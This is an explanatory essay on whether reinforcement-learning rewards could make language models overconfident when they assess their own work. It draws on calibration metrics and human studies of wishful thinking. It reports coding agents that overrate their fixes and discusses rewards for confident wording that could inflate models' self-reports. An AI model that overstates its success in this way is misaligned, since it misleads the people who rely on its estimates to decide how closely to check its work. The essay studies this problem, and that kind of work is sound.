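# Can reward optimization instill motivated overconfidence in a model's self-assessments?

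## What is a model's self-assessment, and when is it overconfident?

A language model's self-assessment is its statement about how likely it is to complete a task, whether its work so far is on track, or whether its finished answer is right. People use these statements to decide how closely to check the work. Automated systems can also use a low estimate to stop an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a code editor) and call in a person. The estimates are usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own fixes for 100 software problems. It estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the fixes worked.

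The information a model can use to assess itself depends on when it is asked. An estimate made before the attempt is a self-prediction. In that experiment, an agent making one could read the problem and browse the code but could not run or change anything. An agent asked during the work saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, and an agent asked afterwards saw the finished fix. The assessor was always a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work, so "self" here means the model, not a single run. This design is reasonable because it keeps ability constant while the information changes, but it leaves out any effect that doing the work might have on the estimate.

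A self-assessment made partway through a task has to concern the whole task, because confidence in each step does not translate into confidence in the whole. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly reports a 50% chance of success for each of two steps. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the actual chance of completing the task depends on how the steps are related. If one coin toss decides both steps and both succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds. The paper also checks self-assessments separately at each stage, because pooling them can let caution early in a run cancel out overconfidence later.

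### Stated confidence and token probabilities

We can get a confidence figure from a model without asking it for one. A language model writes by giving a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the chosen tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. For example, two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, and that a model can do well on either while doing badly on the other. They also count behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer, as a signal of confidence.

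Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, which is not quite the same as the chance that the answer is right. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Token probabilities are also misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the reasoning has settled on option C, the token "C" is nearly certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that this inflated the probability of the answer, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) ran into the same problem in a planned comparison of the two signals. Another way to measure confidence is to repeat the question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) asked a model the same question 100 times and compared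 how often an answer came back with how often it was right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well stated confidence and calibrated token probabilities each predicted two things: whether an answer was right, and whether the model would stand by it instead of abstaining. Stated confidence consistently predicted abstention better than correctness. The token probabilities showed no such tendency in seven of eight test conditions. A stated 90% may therefore partly reflect the model's commitment to an answer. From here on, "confidence" still means stated confidence, because that is the figure users read.

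### Five measures on ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, states its confidence in each one, and succeeds at four. These are made-up figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Task | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | success | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 90% | success | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 85% | failure | 0.7225 |
| 4 | 80% | success | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 75% | success | 0.0625 |
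| 6 | 70% | failure | 0.4900 |
| 7 | 65% | failure | 0.4225 |
| 8 | 60% | failure | 0.3600 |
| 9 | 55% | failure | 0.3025 |
| 10 | 50% | failure | 0.2500 |

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. For example, three in four of the answers it rates at 75% should be right. This agent is far from calibrated. Its confidence on tasks 6 to 10 averages 60%, which implies three successes out of five, but it had none.

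Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus the success rate, so here it is 72.5% − 40% = +32.5 points. A positive figure means the self-assessments are too optimistic. Michael and colleagues adopted this measure from psychology. Across the eleven models they tested, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The four successes and six failures make 24 pairs, and the success has higher confidence in 22 of them, so AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. The two exceptions pair task 3, which failed at 85%, with tasks 4 and 5, which succeeded at 80% and 75%.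 A manager who accepted only work rated 75% or higher would get all four successes and one failure.

So this agent's figures sort good work from bad very well but overstate its success rate by 32.5 points. Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the figures. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the extreme case, a respondent who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, and so discriminates perfectly while being massively overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a milder version in real agents, where three ways of eliciting confidence all gave figures that were useful for ranking but too high to read as probabilities.

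Expected calibration error (ECE) groups tasks into bins by confidence. It takes the absolute gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With bins ten points wide, tasks 1 and 2 average 92.5% confidence and both succeeded, a gap of 7.5 points. The remaining bins have gaps of 32.5, 22.5, 62.5 and 52.5 points, giving an ECE of 35.5 points. This is higher than the overconfidence figure because the agent was slightly underconfident in the top bin, which adds to ECE but subtracts from overconfidence. ECE is also sensitive to the choice of bins. Five-point bins, with one task in each, give 44.5 points on the same data.

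The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors in the last column. Here it is 0.266, and lower is better. It needs no bins and reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Two altered versions of the agent show how much the measures can differ.

| What the agent states | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE (ten-point bins) | Brier score |
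|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | +32.5 points | 0.92 | 35.5 points | 0.266 |
| Every figure lowered by 32.5 points | 0 | 0.92 | 29.5 points | 0.161 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Lowering every confidence figure by the same amount removes the overconfidence and leaves AUROC unchanged, but it does not make the agent calibrated. Tasks 4 and 5 both succeeded but are now at only 47.5% and 42.5%, while the figures for tasks 6 to 10 are still too high. These errors cancel in the average. With one or two tasks per bin, much of that ECE is probably also noise. Stating 40% for every task gives perfect calibration but no information about any particular task. It still gets a better Brier score than the original agent, because inflated confidence hurt the agent's score more than its good ranking of tasks helped.

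*Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) defines "net calibration error" as accuracy minus confidence, so a negative score means the model is overconfident. GPT-3.5, tested in December 2023, got 25% of a set of maths problems right with 99.8% average confidence, for a score of −74.8. Readers of the literature should check the sign because it is easy to misread, and one sentence of this paper describes the GPT-3.5 result as underconfidence.

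### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right, but got three, overestimates himself. If he also thinks he came top of the class when half the class beat him, he overplaces himself. Overprecision is being too certain of an estimate, whether the estimate is too high or too low. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time. People can make one of these errors without making the others. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate their own scores but believe that they did worse than others.

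All of this has counterparts in models. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found overprecision when it asked models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time. Overplacement is harder to test because a model has no obvious peer group. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) prompted models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, then compared the overconfidence of these personas with the model's own. But the same model supplies every answer, so the test compares a model with its own imitations of other people.

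A researcher cannot separate overestimation from overprecision using a confidence figure for a single answer, because being too sure that an answer is right is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. To separate them, the researcher has to ask for an estimate of something like a total score, and then for how certain that estimate is. For example, a student who is convinced she failed an exam she passed is overprecise, but she underestimates herself. The discussion below concerns overestimation, measured by comparing a stated chance of success with the result.

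### Where the training score comes from

One possible reason the figures would run high is reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model then repeatedly produces several outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For example, if three of eight attempts at a maths problem score 1 and the other five score 0, the average is 0.375. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) raises the probability of the three attempts above that average and lowers the probability of the other five. Formally, the goal is to find the parameters θ that maximise the expected value of *R*(*y*, *y*\*), where *y* is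 an output sampled from the model, *y*\* is the reference answer and *R* is the reward.

Reward optimization can change the likelihood of every word in an output. If a high-scoring answer ends with "I am 95% sure", that phrase can become more likely along with the rest, whether or not it affected the score.

Much depends on what produces the score. One option is a reward model, a separate model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to give the higher score to the answer they would prefer. Developers can also instruct a general-purpose language model to judge the outputs, with or without a reference answer. Where a task allows it, a program can check the answer automatically. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a box, where a rule could verify it, and ran the model's code against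 test cases. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that scores from automatic checks are also called verifiable rewards. Labs combine these sources. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one training stage that used automatic rules, a judge model with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

Reward sources differ in whether a confident tone can raise the score. A reward model or a judge scores the wording, and if assured wording gets a higher score regardless of quality, the model is training on an appearance reward. A program that checks only the boxed answer can give a correctness-only reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which claims of certainty can't change. But confidence may rise after training for reasons other than what was rewarded. The survey cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards did as well as correct ones for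 some models, so training can change a model in ways that have little to do with what the score measures.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* attributes inflated figures to an agent's incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. That may be right, but a model with poor evidence about its own abilities could produce the same figures with nothing to gain from them. Informational miscalibration is error that comes from missing, noisy or outdated evidence and that better evidence would remove. Overconfidence is motivated if its size depends on the reward for a high self-assessment while the available information stays fixed. Either could have produced the ten-task table above. A record of its past results should help a model that lacks information, while motivated overconfidence calls for a change in what training rewards.

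## How can overconfidence arise without wishful thinking?

A reasoner can overestimate its chances of success even when it is careful, honest and indifferent to the outcome. Economists and psychologists have found several ways this can happen in people. Most of their explanations start from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A person who follows the rule starts with a prior, which is her expectation before seeing the evidence, and adjusts it to account for the evidence. If her prior is wrong or her evidence is poor, she can end up too optimistic without wishful thinking.

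### Hard tasks and noisy evidence

A student who has just finished a quiz has a rough feeling for how it went. If it seems to have gone far worse than she expected, the quiz may have been hard, but the feeling may also be off. Her best guess therefore lies somewhere between the feeling and her expectation. Moore and Healy express this as a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − *w*) × prior mean + *w* × evidence

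Here *w*, the weight on the evidence, is the variance of true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. It is close to 1 when the evidence is precise and close to 0 when the evidence is mostly noise.

Suppose an agent expects to succeed at 60% of its tasks, and estimates its chance of success on each task by giving equal weight to that expectation and to the evidence about the task. On tasks where its true success rate is 20%, its average estimate will be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, which is 20 points too high. On tasks where its true rate is 90%, its average estimate will be 75%, which is 15 points too low. If it gets three hard tasks for every four easy ones, its overall success rate is 60% and the errors cancel out. But a researcher who tests it only on the hard tasks will find it overconfident by 20 points. This matters for language models because researchers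 tend to test them on hard benchmarks, since one that all the models find easy is not much use for comparing them.

Moore and Healy tested the idea on 82 students, who each took 18 quizzes of ten trivia questions and earned more for accurate estimates of their scores. On the hard quizzes, the students got 0.71 questions right on average but estimated 1.50. On the easy quizzes they got 8.86 and estimated 8.64, and on the medium ones their estimates were almost exactly right. Students who were less sure of their scores made larger errors in both directions, as we would expect if noisy evidence was the cause. Some of the error on hard quizzes may instead arise because a student who got nothing right cannot underestimate her score.

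Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, found a similar pattern among 410 people who solved anagrams in a game of double or quits. The players were underconfident when the task was new and easy, and became overconfident as it got harder. The paper's explanation does not require people to enjoy optimism, but it does involve imperfect reasoning. The players hardly noticed differences in difficulty unless these were very large, and the model also assumes that people move away from an estimate when they doubt it.

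### Why counting optimists proves nothing

Svenson (1981) found that 77% of his Swedish subjects thought they drove more safely than the median driver. At most half of any group can be above its median, so many researchers took results like this as proof of overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that rational people could give the same answers.

Suppose half of people are skilled, and everyone takes a test that the skilled pass 90% of the time and the unskilled pass 60% of the time. Then 75% of people pass, with 45% being skilled and 30% unskilled, so someone who passes has a 45/75 = 60% chance of being skilled. Three-quarters of people therefore rightly think they are probably skilled, although only half are. The 25% who fail have a 5/25 = 20% chance of being skilled. The average belief is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, which equals the actual share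 of skilled people.

An easy test produces many mild optimists and a few strong pessimists, and a hard test does the opposite. Suppose half of the people taking a test are skilled, and 40% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled pass. Then 75% of people would fail and rightly conclude that they were probably unskilled. We can therefore infer how easy the test was from how many people place themselves above or below the median, but not whether anyone made a mistake.

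More detailed rankings can reveal an error, but the threshold is high. In *Overconfidence?*, an earlier version of the paper, Benoît and Dubra (2007) showed that up to 40% of people can rationally place themselves in the top 20% if they rank themselves by the median of their beliefs. In Svenson's American group, 46% placed themselves in the top 20% for driving skill, which is only 6 percentage points above that limit.

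The average belief is a much better test. If people start from a correct prior and follow Bayes' rule, misleading evidence will make some too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but these errors must cancel out over a large group. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, asked 74 students to estimate their chances of finishing in the top half on an easy quiz. The average answer was 67.2%. It should have been 50%, or at most 52% given how the experiment rounded answers.

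An average that is too high must come from either a wrong prior or a bias, and we can't fully tell the two apart from this experiment. A student who does well on the practice questions may credit her own skill when the quiz is easy for everyone, which would be a wrong prior about the quiz, not wishful thinking. The incentive to be accurate was also weak, since a student who overstated her chances by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average.

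Overconfidence in a model, as measured here, is also a gap between averages, so the arithmetic of passing and failing an easy test can't explain why GPT-5.2-Codex overrated its own fixes. Either its expectations of its own performance on these tasks were too high, or something biased its estimates.

### Choosing the option that looks best

An agent can also become overconfident by choosing among actions. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, pointed out that someone who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed will more often pick one he has overrated than one he has underrated.

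For example, suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways, each of which works half the time. Its estimate for each is independently 20 points too high or too low, with equal probability, so neither estimate is biased. The agent chooses the fix with the higher estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 70%, so its confidence in the chosen fix is 70%. The rest of the time, both are 30%. Its average confidence in the chosen fix is therefore 60%, which is 10 points too high. With four possible fixes, the average would be 67.5%.

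A sufficiently careful agent would correct for this by lowering its estimate of whichever option ranked highest. Van den Steen's agents have no reason to, because they start from different priors and each reasons correctly from its own. An outsider can see that they are too optimistic about their choices, but they can't. An earlier paper, *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), showed that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck, which makes it harder to learn.

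If selection explains a model's overconfidence, the error should grow with the number of approaches the model considers and shrink when someone else chooses the approach. Selection can explain little of the overconfidence when a model answers a question without weighing alternatives.

### A test on trainee truck drivers

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, tested whether honest Bayesian reasoning could explain how people rank themselves. They gave 1,063 trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest a numeracy test, and 1,016 of them also took an IQ test. Before and after each test, trainees guessed which fifth of their group they would fall into, and they earned $2 for every correct guess. Very few placed themselves in the bottom two-fifths, and well over 60% chose the top two-fifths.

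As Benoît and Dubra had shown, that alone proves little. So Burks and colleagues derived a stricter condition. Let *q*ₗ(*k*) be the share of people in fifth *l* who place themselves in fifth *k*. If everyone starts from the same correct prior, follows Bayes' rule and truthfully names his most likely position, then

*q*ₖ(*k*) ≥ *q*ₗ(*k*) for every *l*.

In other words, people in the middle fifth must be the most likely to say "middle fifth". On the numeracy test, 18% of them said so, compared with 27% of the fifth below them and 40% of the bottom fifth. A trainee who felt average would have had a better chance of winning the $2 by guessing the bottom fifth.

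To test whether chance could explain this, Burks and colleagues found the pattern of answers that met the condition and was closest to the data, then simulated 100,000 samples from it. Only 0.1% of the simulated samples for the numeracy test, and 0.5% of those for the IQ test, fitted that pattern as badly as the real answers did.

So at least one of the assumptions is false for these trainees, but the test can't show which. The trainees might have started from different priors, updated badly or exaggerated. Benoît and colleagues add that people would also fail the test if they misunderstood what the quiz measured, and that a trainee may have lost little money by placing himself in a higher fifth than he believed he was in.

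When Burks and colleagues offered the trainees their exact results, those who ranked themselves higher were more likely to want to know. This contradicts the theory that people protect a flattering view of themselves by avoiding information that might spoil it. With each step up in self-ranking, the chance of asking rose by about 3 percentage points for the IQ test and 6 for numeracy. Among trainees who scored above the median on a measure of social dominance, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 33% of the others, although 20% of each group belonged there. Burks and colleagues concluded that the trainees were trying to impress other people, but could not tell whether the trainees believed their own rankings.

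### Honest sources of error in a language model

A language model could be overconfident for similar reasons. Four sources of honest error seem likely, and they do not all bias its self-assessments in the same direction.

A model can misjudge its own abilities because it learns about language models from text that people wrote before it existed. Much of that text describes weaker systems, which should make the model underconfident, especially at things that earlier models did badly. Text about people may instead make it overconfident, because people publish more working solutions than abandoned attempts, which can make success look more common than it is. In both cases the model's estimates should follow the reputation of whoever the text describes, so two models of different ability should give similar estimates if they learned from similar text.

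A model's abilities also change during training, so anything it learned about them early on may be out of date. Training usually makes a model better, so outdated beliefs should cause underconfidence, mostly in the skills that improved the most. They would cause overconfidence only in skills that got worse.

A more promising explanation of overconfidence is that the test tasks are harder than the training tasks. A model that succeeded at 80% of its training tasks might reasonably expect to do about as well on new ones. But this can't easily account for a gap as large as the one GPT-5.2-Codex showed when its estimates averaged 73% and its actual success rate was 35%. In Moore and Healy's formula, a prior of 80% produces that average estimate only if the evidence has a weight of about 16%. If the evidence had a weight of 50%, the prior would have to be 111%, which is impossible. Either the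 model learned very little from reading its finished fixes, or what it saw misled it into overestimating its success. The second is quite plausible and wouldn't require wishful thinking, because a model that overlooks a bug when it writes code may overlook it again when it reviews the code.

Finally, a model usually starts a new conversation with no record of which of its past answers were right. This leaves a wrong prior uncorrected, whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Without that record, the model's estimates should also stay close to some usual figure, whatever the task.

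If a prior that is too high causes the overconfidence, the model should still be underconfident on tasks that are easy enough. A model that gains from looking competent has no obvious reason to understate a near-certain success, so underconfidence on easy tasks is some evidence against a motive. But it doesn't rule one out. Suppose training has taught the agent from earlier, which expects 60%, to add 10 points to every estimate. It will state 50% on the hard tasks and 85% on the easy ones, and so will an honest agent that expects 80%. We can't tell these two agents apart by varying the difficulty of the tasks. Nor does a lack of underconfidence establish a motive, because a model that expects to succeed 95% of the time will be overconfident on almost everything, even if it is honest.

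Feedback should help more, because it can correct a prior. Suppose a model's prior estimate of its success rate is 80%, with as much weight as ten past tasks, eight of them successful. If we then show it its results on 20 similar tasks, of which it got 7 right, its estimate for the next one should fall to (8 + 7)/(10 + 20) = 50%. After 100 tasks with 35 successes, the estimate should be 39%. If the estimate doesn't respond to such a record, the cause is something other than missing information, though the model may simply be unable to use the record.

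Experiments with people suggest some caution here. The students in Moore and Healy's study learned their true scores after every quiz, but their errors did not steadily decline over the 18 rounds. However, they had little to correct, because before the quizzes they expected to get 5.36 questions right on average, close to their actual average. They also had no way of knowing how hard the next quiz would be.

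In Grossman and Owens's *An Unlucky Feeling* (2010), participants took a ten-question quiz and then overestimated their scores by 1.14 questions on average. Each then received a number within two points of their true score, and the average overestimate fell to 0.67. But when they predicted their scores on a second, similar quiz, they were almost as overconfident as before the first. They had learned about their performance on the first quiz but not much about their ability. Grossman and Owens attributed the remaining error to participants' high priors, because participants had not been biased in how they used the feedback.

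Even ideal reasoners may stay overconfident as they gain experience. In *Rationally misplaced confidence*, Lemoine (2024) showed that overconfidence can persist when effort and ability reinforce each other, because people's beliefs about their ability affect how hard they try, and their effort affects how much they learn from the result. Something similar might happen to an agent that gives up early on tasks it expects to fail. A fair test of whether feedback corrects overconfidence would therefore give the model results from the same kind of task, including tasks it would not have chosen to attempt.

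## How have experiments isolated wishful thinking in people?

The honest errors described above don't depend on what a person hopes is true. Experimenters can therefore look for wishful thinking by changing what people stand to gain while keeping their evidence the same. If people's estimates then change, missing information can't be the reason. This is hard to do in practice, because most ways of raising someone's stake in a belief also affect what they know or how they think about the question.

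Researchers define "wishful thinking" and "overconfidence" differently. Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, use "optimism" or "wishful thinking" for overestimating the chance of a preferred outcome, and "overconfidence" for overestimating one's own performance. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, treat overconfidence as something that wishful thinking can produce. Here, "wishful thinking" means judging any outcome more likely because one desires it, whether it is a rising share price or a high test score.

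### The price of a pleasant belief

In standard economics, beliefs matter only because they guide decisions, so accurate ones are best. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) added that people also enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism has a benefit to weigh against the bad decisions it causes. Bénabou and Tirole (2002) proposed that confidence can also be useful, since someone with weak self-control may persist at a hard task if she thinks she is good at it. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) places both ideas among theories in which people have reasons to manage their own confidence.

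Such a theory needs some limit, or people would believe whatever pleased them. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, assume that a belief costs more the further it is from what an objective observer would believe. They base the cost on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In Burgh and Melo's version, a person with an honest belief *q* adopts the belief *p* that maximises

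(expected utility under *p*) − δ × (divergence of *p* from *q*)

where δ is the cost of distorting beliefs. When there are only two outcomes, success and failure, the solution is

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × exp(stake/δ)

The stake is how much better off the person would be with success than with failure. Suppose it equals δ, so that stake/δ = 1 and the odds increase by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72. If her unbiased estimate of success is 50%, the bias raises her odds from 1 to 2.72, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72 = 73%. If her unbiased estimate is 20%, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and she believes her chance is 40%. With nothing at stake, the factor is exp(0) = 1, so there is no bias.

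| Honest belief | Nothing at stake | Stake/cost = 1 | Stake/cost = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

In the formula, a desire adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, just as a piece of favourable evidence would. This means nobody can spot wishful thinking from a single estimate, so experimenters need to know or control the evidence that people have.

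Burgh and Melo show that people lean towards better outcomes under a wide range of cost functions, but the amount depends on the function, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously. With a cost based on squared differences, the same stake and the same δ would turn 50% into 62.5% and 20% into 28%. Some cost functions allow people to rule out a bad outcome completely, or to believe in a good one that is impossible.

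If optimism is a trade-off, paying people for accuracy should reduce it. Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, put this in a simple formula:

bias = α/(*M* + 2β)

Here α is how much the person enjoys the belief, *M* is the prize for accuracy and β is the mental strain of distorting reality. A larger prize reduces the bias, but only slightly if the strain is already high.

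### Estimates that don't involve one's ability

The simplest way to rule out mistakes about one's own ability is to ask people to predict something that doesn't depend on it. In *Wishful Thinking* (not the Caplin and Leahy paper of the same title), Mayraz (2011) showed people charts of an asset's past price and asked them to predict a future price. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some also received an award that rose with the price, and others one that fell with it. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low ones.

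Caution about money should have made the participants' predictions pessimistic. Someone whose award rises with the price can insure herself by predicting a low price, because she then earns the accuracy bonus when her award is small. The participants were optimistic despite this incentive.

The bias was also smaller for charts that left people less uncertain, as the exponential formula implies. If an honest forecast is a bell curve with variance σ², and each extra dollar on the price is worth *a* to the forecaster, then wishful thinking moves the curve up by *a*σ²/δ. Halving the standard deviation would cut the bias to a quarter. But the bias did not depend on how much Mayraz paid for accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with a deliberate trade-off. Either the mental burden of distorting a belief far outweighed the payments, or people didn't notice the bias and so had no reason to correct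 it.

This experiment shows that a financial interest can change a forecast. It leaves open how much of people's overconfidence about themselves has the same cause, since the forecasts were not about anyone's ability. Heger and Papageorge tried to measure both wishful thinking and overconfidence in the same people. Their 125 participants saw jars of black and white balls on a screen and were paid for accurately estimating the chances of drawing white. In some rounds they also had a lottery ticket that was worth more if more white balls were drawn. In others, each correct answer they gave to an IQ question added a white ball to the jar, but they did not find out which answers were correct.

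| Condition | Lottery ticket favours white | Correct answers add white balls | Average change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | no | – |
| Payment | yes | no | +0.3 points |
| Performance | no | yes | +3 points |
| Combined | yes | yes | +2 points |

On average, then, the lottery ticket alone had almost no effect. Heger and Papageorge estimate a payment effect of 6 points when they control for the order of the tasks and the contents of the jar, but that figure probably describes one particular jar and order, so the 0.3 points is a better guide to the average participant.

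The average was small, but people varied. Those whom the lottery ticket made 10 points more optimistic typically overrated their own performance by an extra 6.6 points. Part of this link could be an artefact, because both figures subtract the same baseline estimate, but Heger and Papageorge found a similar relationship when they controlled for the baseline in another way. They also calculated that a researcher who used only the combined condition would misclassify 29% of cases, for instance by calling an underconfident person overconfident.

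The experiment doesn't fully separate the two biases. Participants earned $2 for every correct IQ answer, so those who believed they had answered well also believed they had earned more money. Some of the measured overconfidence could therefore be wishful thinking about the payment. Cautious participants may also have used the lottery ticket to hedge, which would hide some of their optimism.

### Good news and bad news

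Another approach is to track people's beliefs as evidence arrives. Mobius and colleagues gave undergraduates an IQ test and asked them how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each student then received four reports of "top" or "bottom", each with a 75% chance of being correct, and made a new estimate after each one. The students knew how reliable the reports were, so Bayes' rule gives exactly how much each report should have changed their estimates.

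The main analysis covers 656 students, excluding those who never changed their estimates or changed them in the wrong direction. Measured in log odds, these students responded to good news 37% as strongly as they should have, and to bad news 30% as strongly. A student whose estimate starts at 50% should raise it to 75% after a good report or lower it to 25% after a bad one. At the measured rates, she would move it only to 60% or 42%. The clearest evidence of bias comes from the 224 students who received two good reports and two bad ones. These reports cancel out, so the students' estimates should have ended where they began, but they rose by 4.8 points on average.

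This could still be a general weakness in handling probabilities. To test this, Mobius and colleagues had some of the same students estimate a robot's ability a month later. The students started from about the same probability and, where possible, saw the same reports. They responded about twice as strongly to news about the robot as to news about themselves. The gap between their responses to good and bad news also shrank in relative terms, but the change was not statistically significant.

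Only 39 students in the follow-up met the criteria for the main analysis. Among them, the difference between good and bad news wasn't significant even when it concerned their own scores (*p* = 0.30), so the robot test could hardly have shown that the difference disappeared. The evidence is solid that people underreact to all news about themselves, including good news. Mobius and colleagues argue that this too is motivated, because someone who discounts bad news to protect her self-image would sometimes become wildly overconfident, and updating slowly keeps her from making serious mistakes. That fits their theory, but the idea that people want to think well of themselves would not lead most of us to expect them to underreact to good news.

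The same theory can also explain why the more confident truck drivers were keener to see their test results. This makes their keenness weak evidence against a wish to protect one's self-image, although Burks and colleagues counted it as such evidence. In Mobius and colleagues' model, people with low confidence avoid the truth because it would probably spoil what remains of their self-image, while confident people welcome it. About 9% of the students in Mobius and colleagues' experiment would have paid not to learn which half they were in, and confident students were less likely to be among them.

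Other experiments have not consistently found that people give more weight to good news. Grossman and Owens found no such bias in how people used feedback on their quiz scores. The evidence is mixed according to Drobner and Goerg, who point out that estimates about oneself and estimates about something neutral may differ in more ways than whether ego is involved. For example, people may start with vaguer beliefs about one than about the other.

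To get around this, Drobner and Goerg kept the subject of the estimate the same and changed how much people cared about it. In Munich, 419 participants took an IQ test and estimated their chance of being in the top half. Some then read an article about how well IQ predicts income and health, while others read that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence. Next, everyone received two reports, each correct two-thirds of the time. Final estimates were 4.8 points higher among those who read that IQ matters (*p* = 0.026). Those who read the dismissive article showed no bias towards good news.

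Most of the effect seemed to come from people who had received two good reports. This counts against the explanation that an article linking IQ to success might have given successful students a legitimate reason to raise their estimates, since that would have raised estimates whatever the reports said. Drobner and Goerg call the pattern suggestive because it relies on comparing small groups. They also found that people who received bad news later rated the test as less important and said they had tried less hard. People can protect their self-image this way without changing their estimates, so an experiment that measures only estimates would miss it.

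Participants' expectations about learning the truth may explain some of the conflicting results. According to Drobner and Goerg, an earlier experiment by Drobner (2022) found that people stopped favouring good news when they expected to learn the truth immediately. Drobner and Goerg therefore told their own participants that they would not learn their true rank during the experiment.

In *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) avoided the question of how strongly people should react by sending them messages with no useful information. Online participants guessed how many of 100 others they had outscored on a quiz, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true number was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge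 which. Since they thought both directions were equally likely, neither message should have seemed more trustworthy.

Among the 975 participants in the analysis, men trusted flattering messages more than unflattering ones, while women trusted both equally. Men had also overestimated their rank by 5.8 points on average, while women had underestimated theirs by only 0.8. Both sexes put more trust in news that favoured their political party, so women were also prone to wishful thinking on some topics. The design depends on people giving an honest middle guess, because a man who modestly understated his rank would have good reason to believe a message that it was higher.

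### Vague standards

Much of the older evidence for motivated overconfidence comes from asking people whether they are better than average at something loosely defined. Two drivers can both claim to be better than average if one is thinking of caution and the other of quick reactions. Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, ran six experiments to see how much of the effect depends on such loose definitions. Motivation inflated people's beliefs that they were better than average, but the bias became smaller or disappeared when the researchers clarified the standard of assessment or the definition of the trait.

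Task difficulty affected people's self-assessments more consistently than motivation did, including on maths and logic problems. Logg and colleagues conclude that people mostly choose flattering definitions rather than delude themselves about their performance. They also think earlier researchers exaggerated the role of motivation by asking vague questions.

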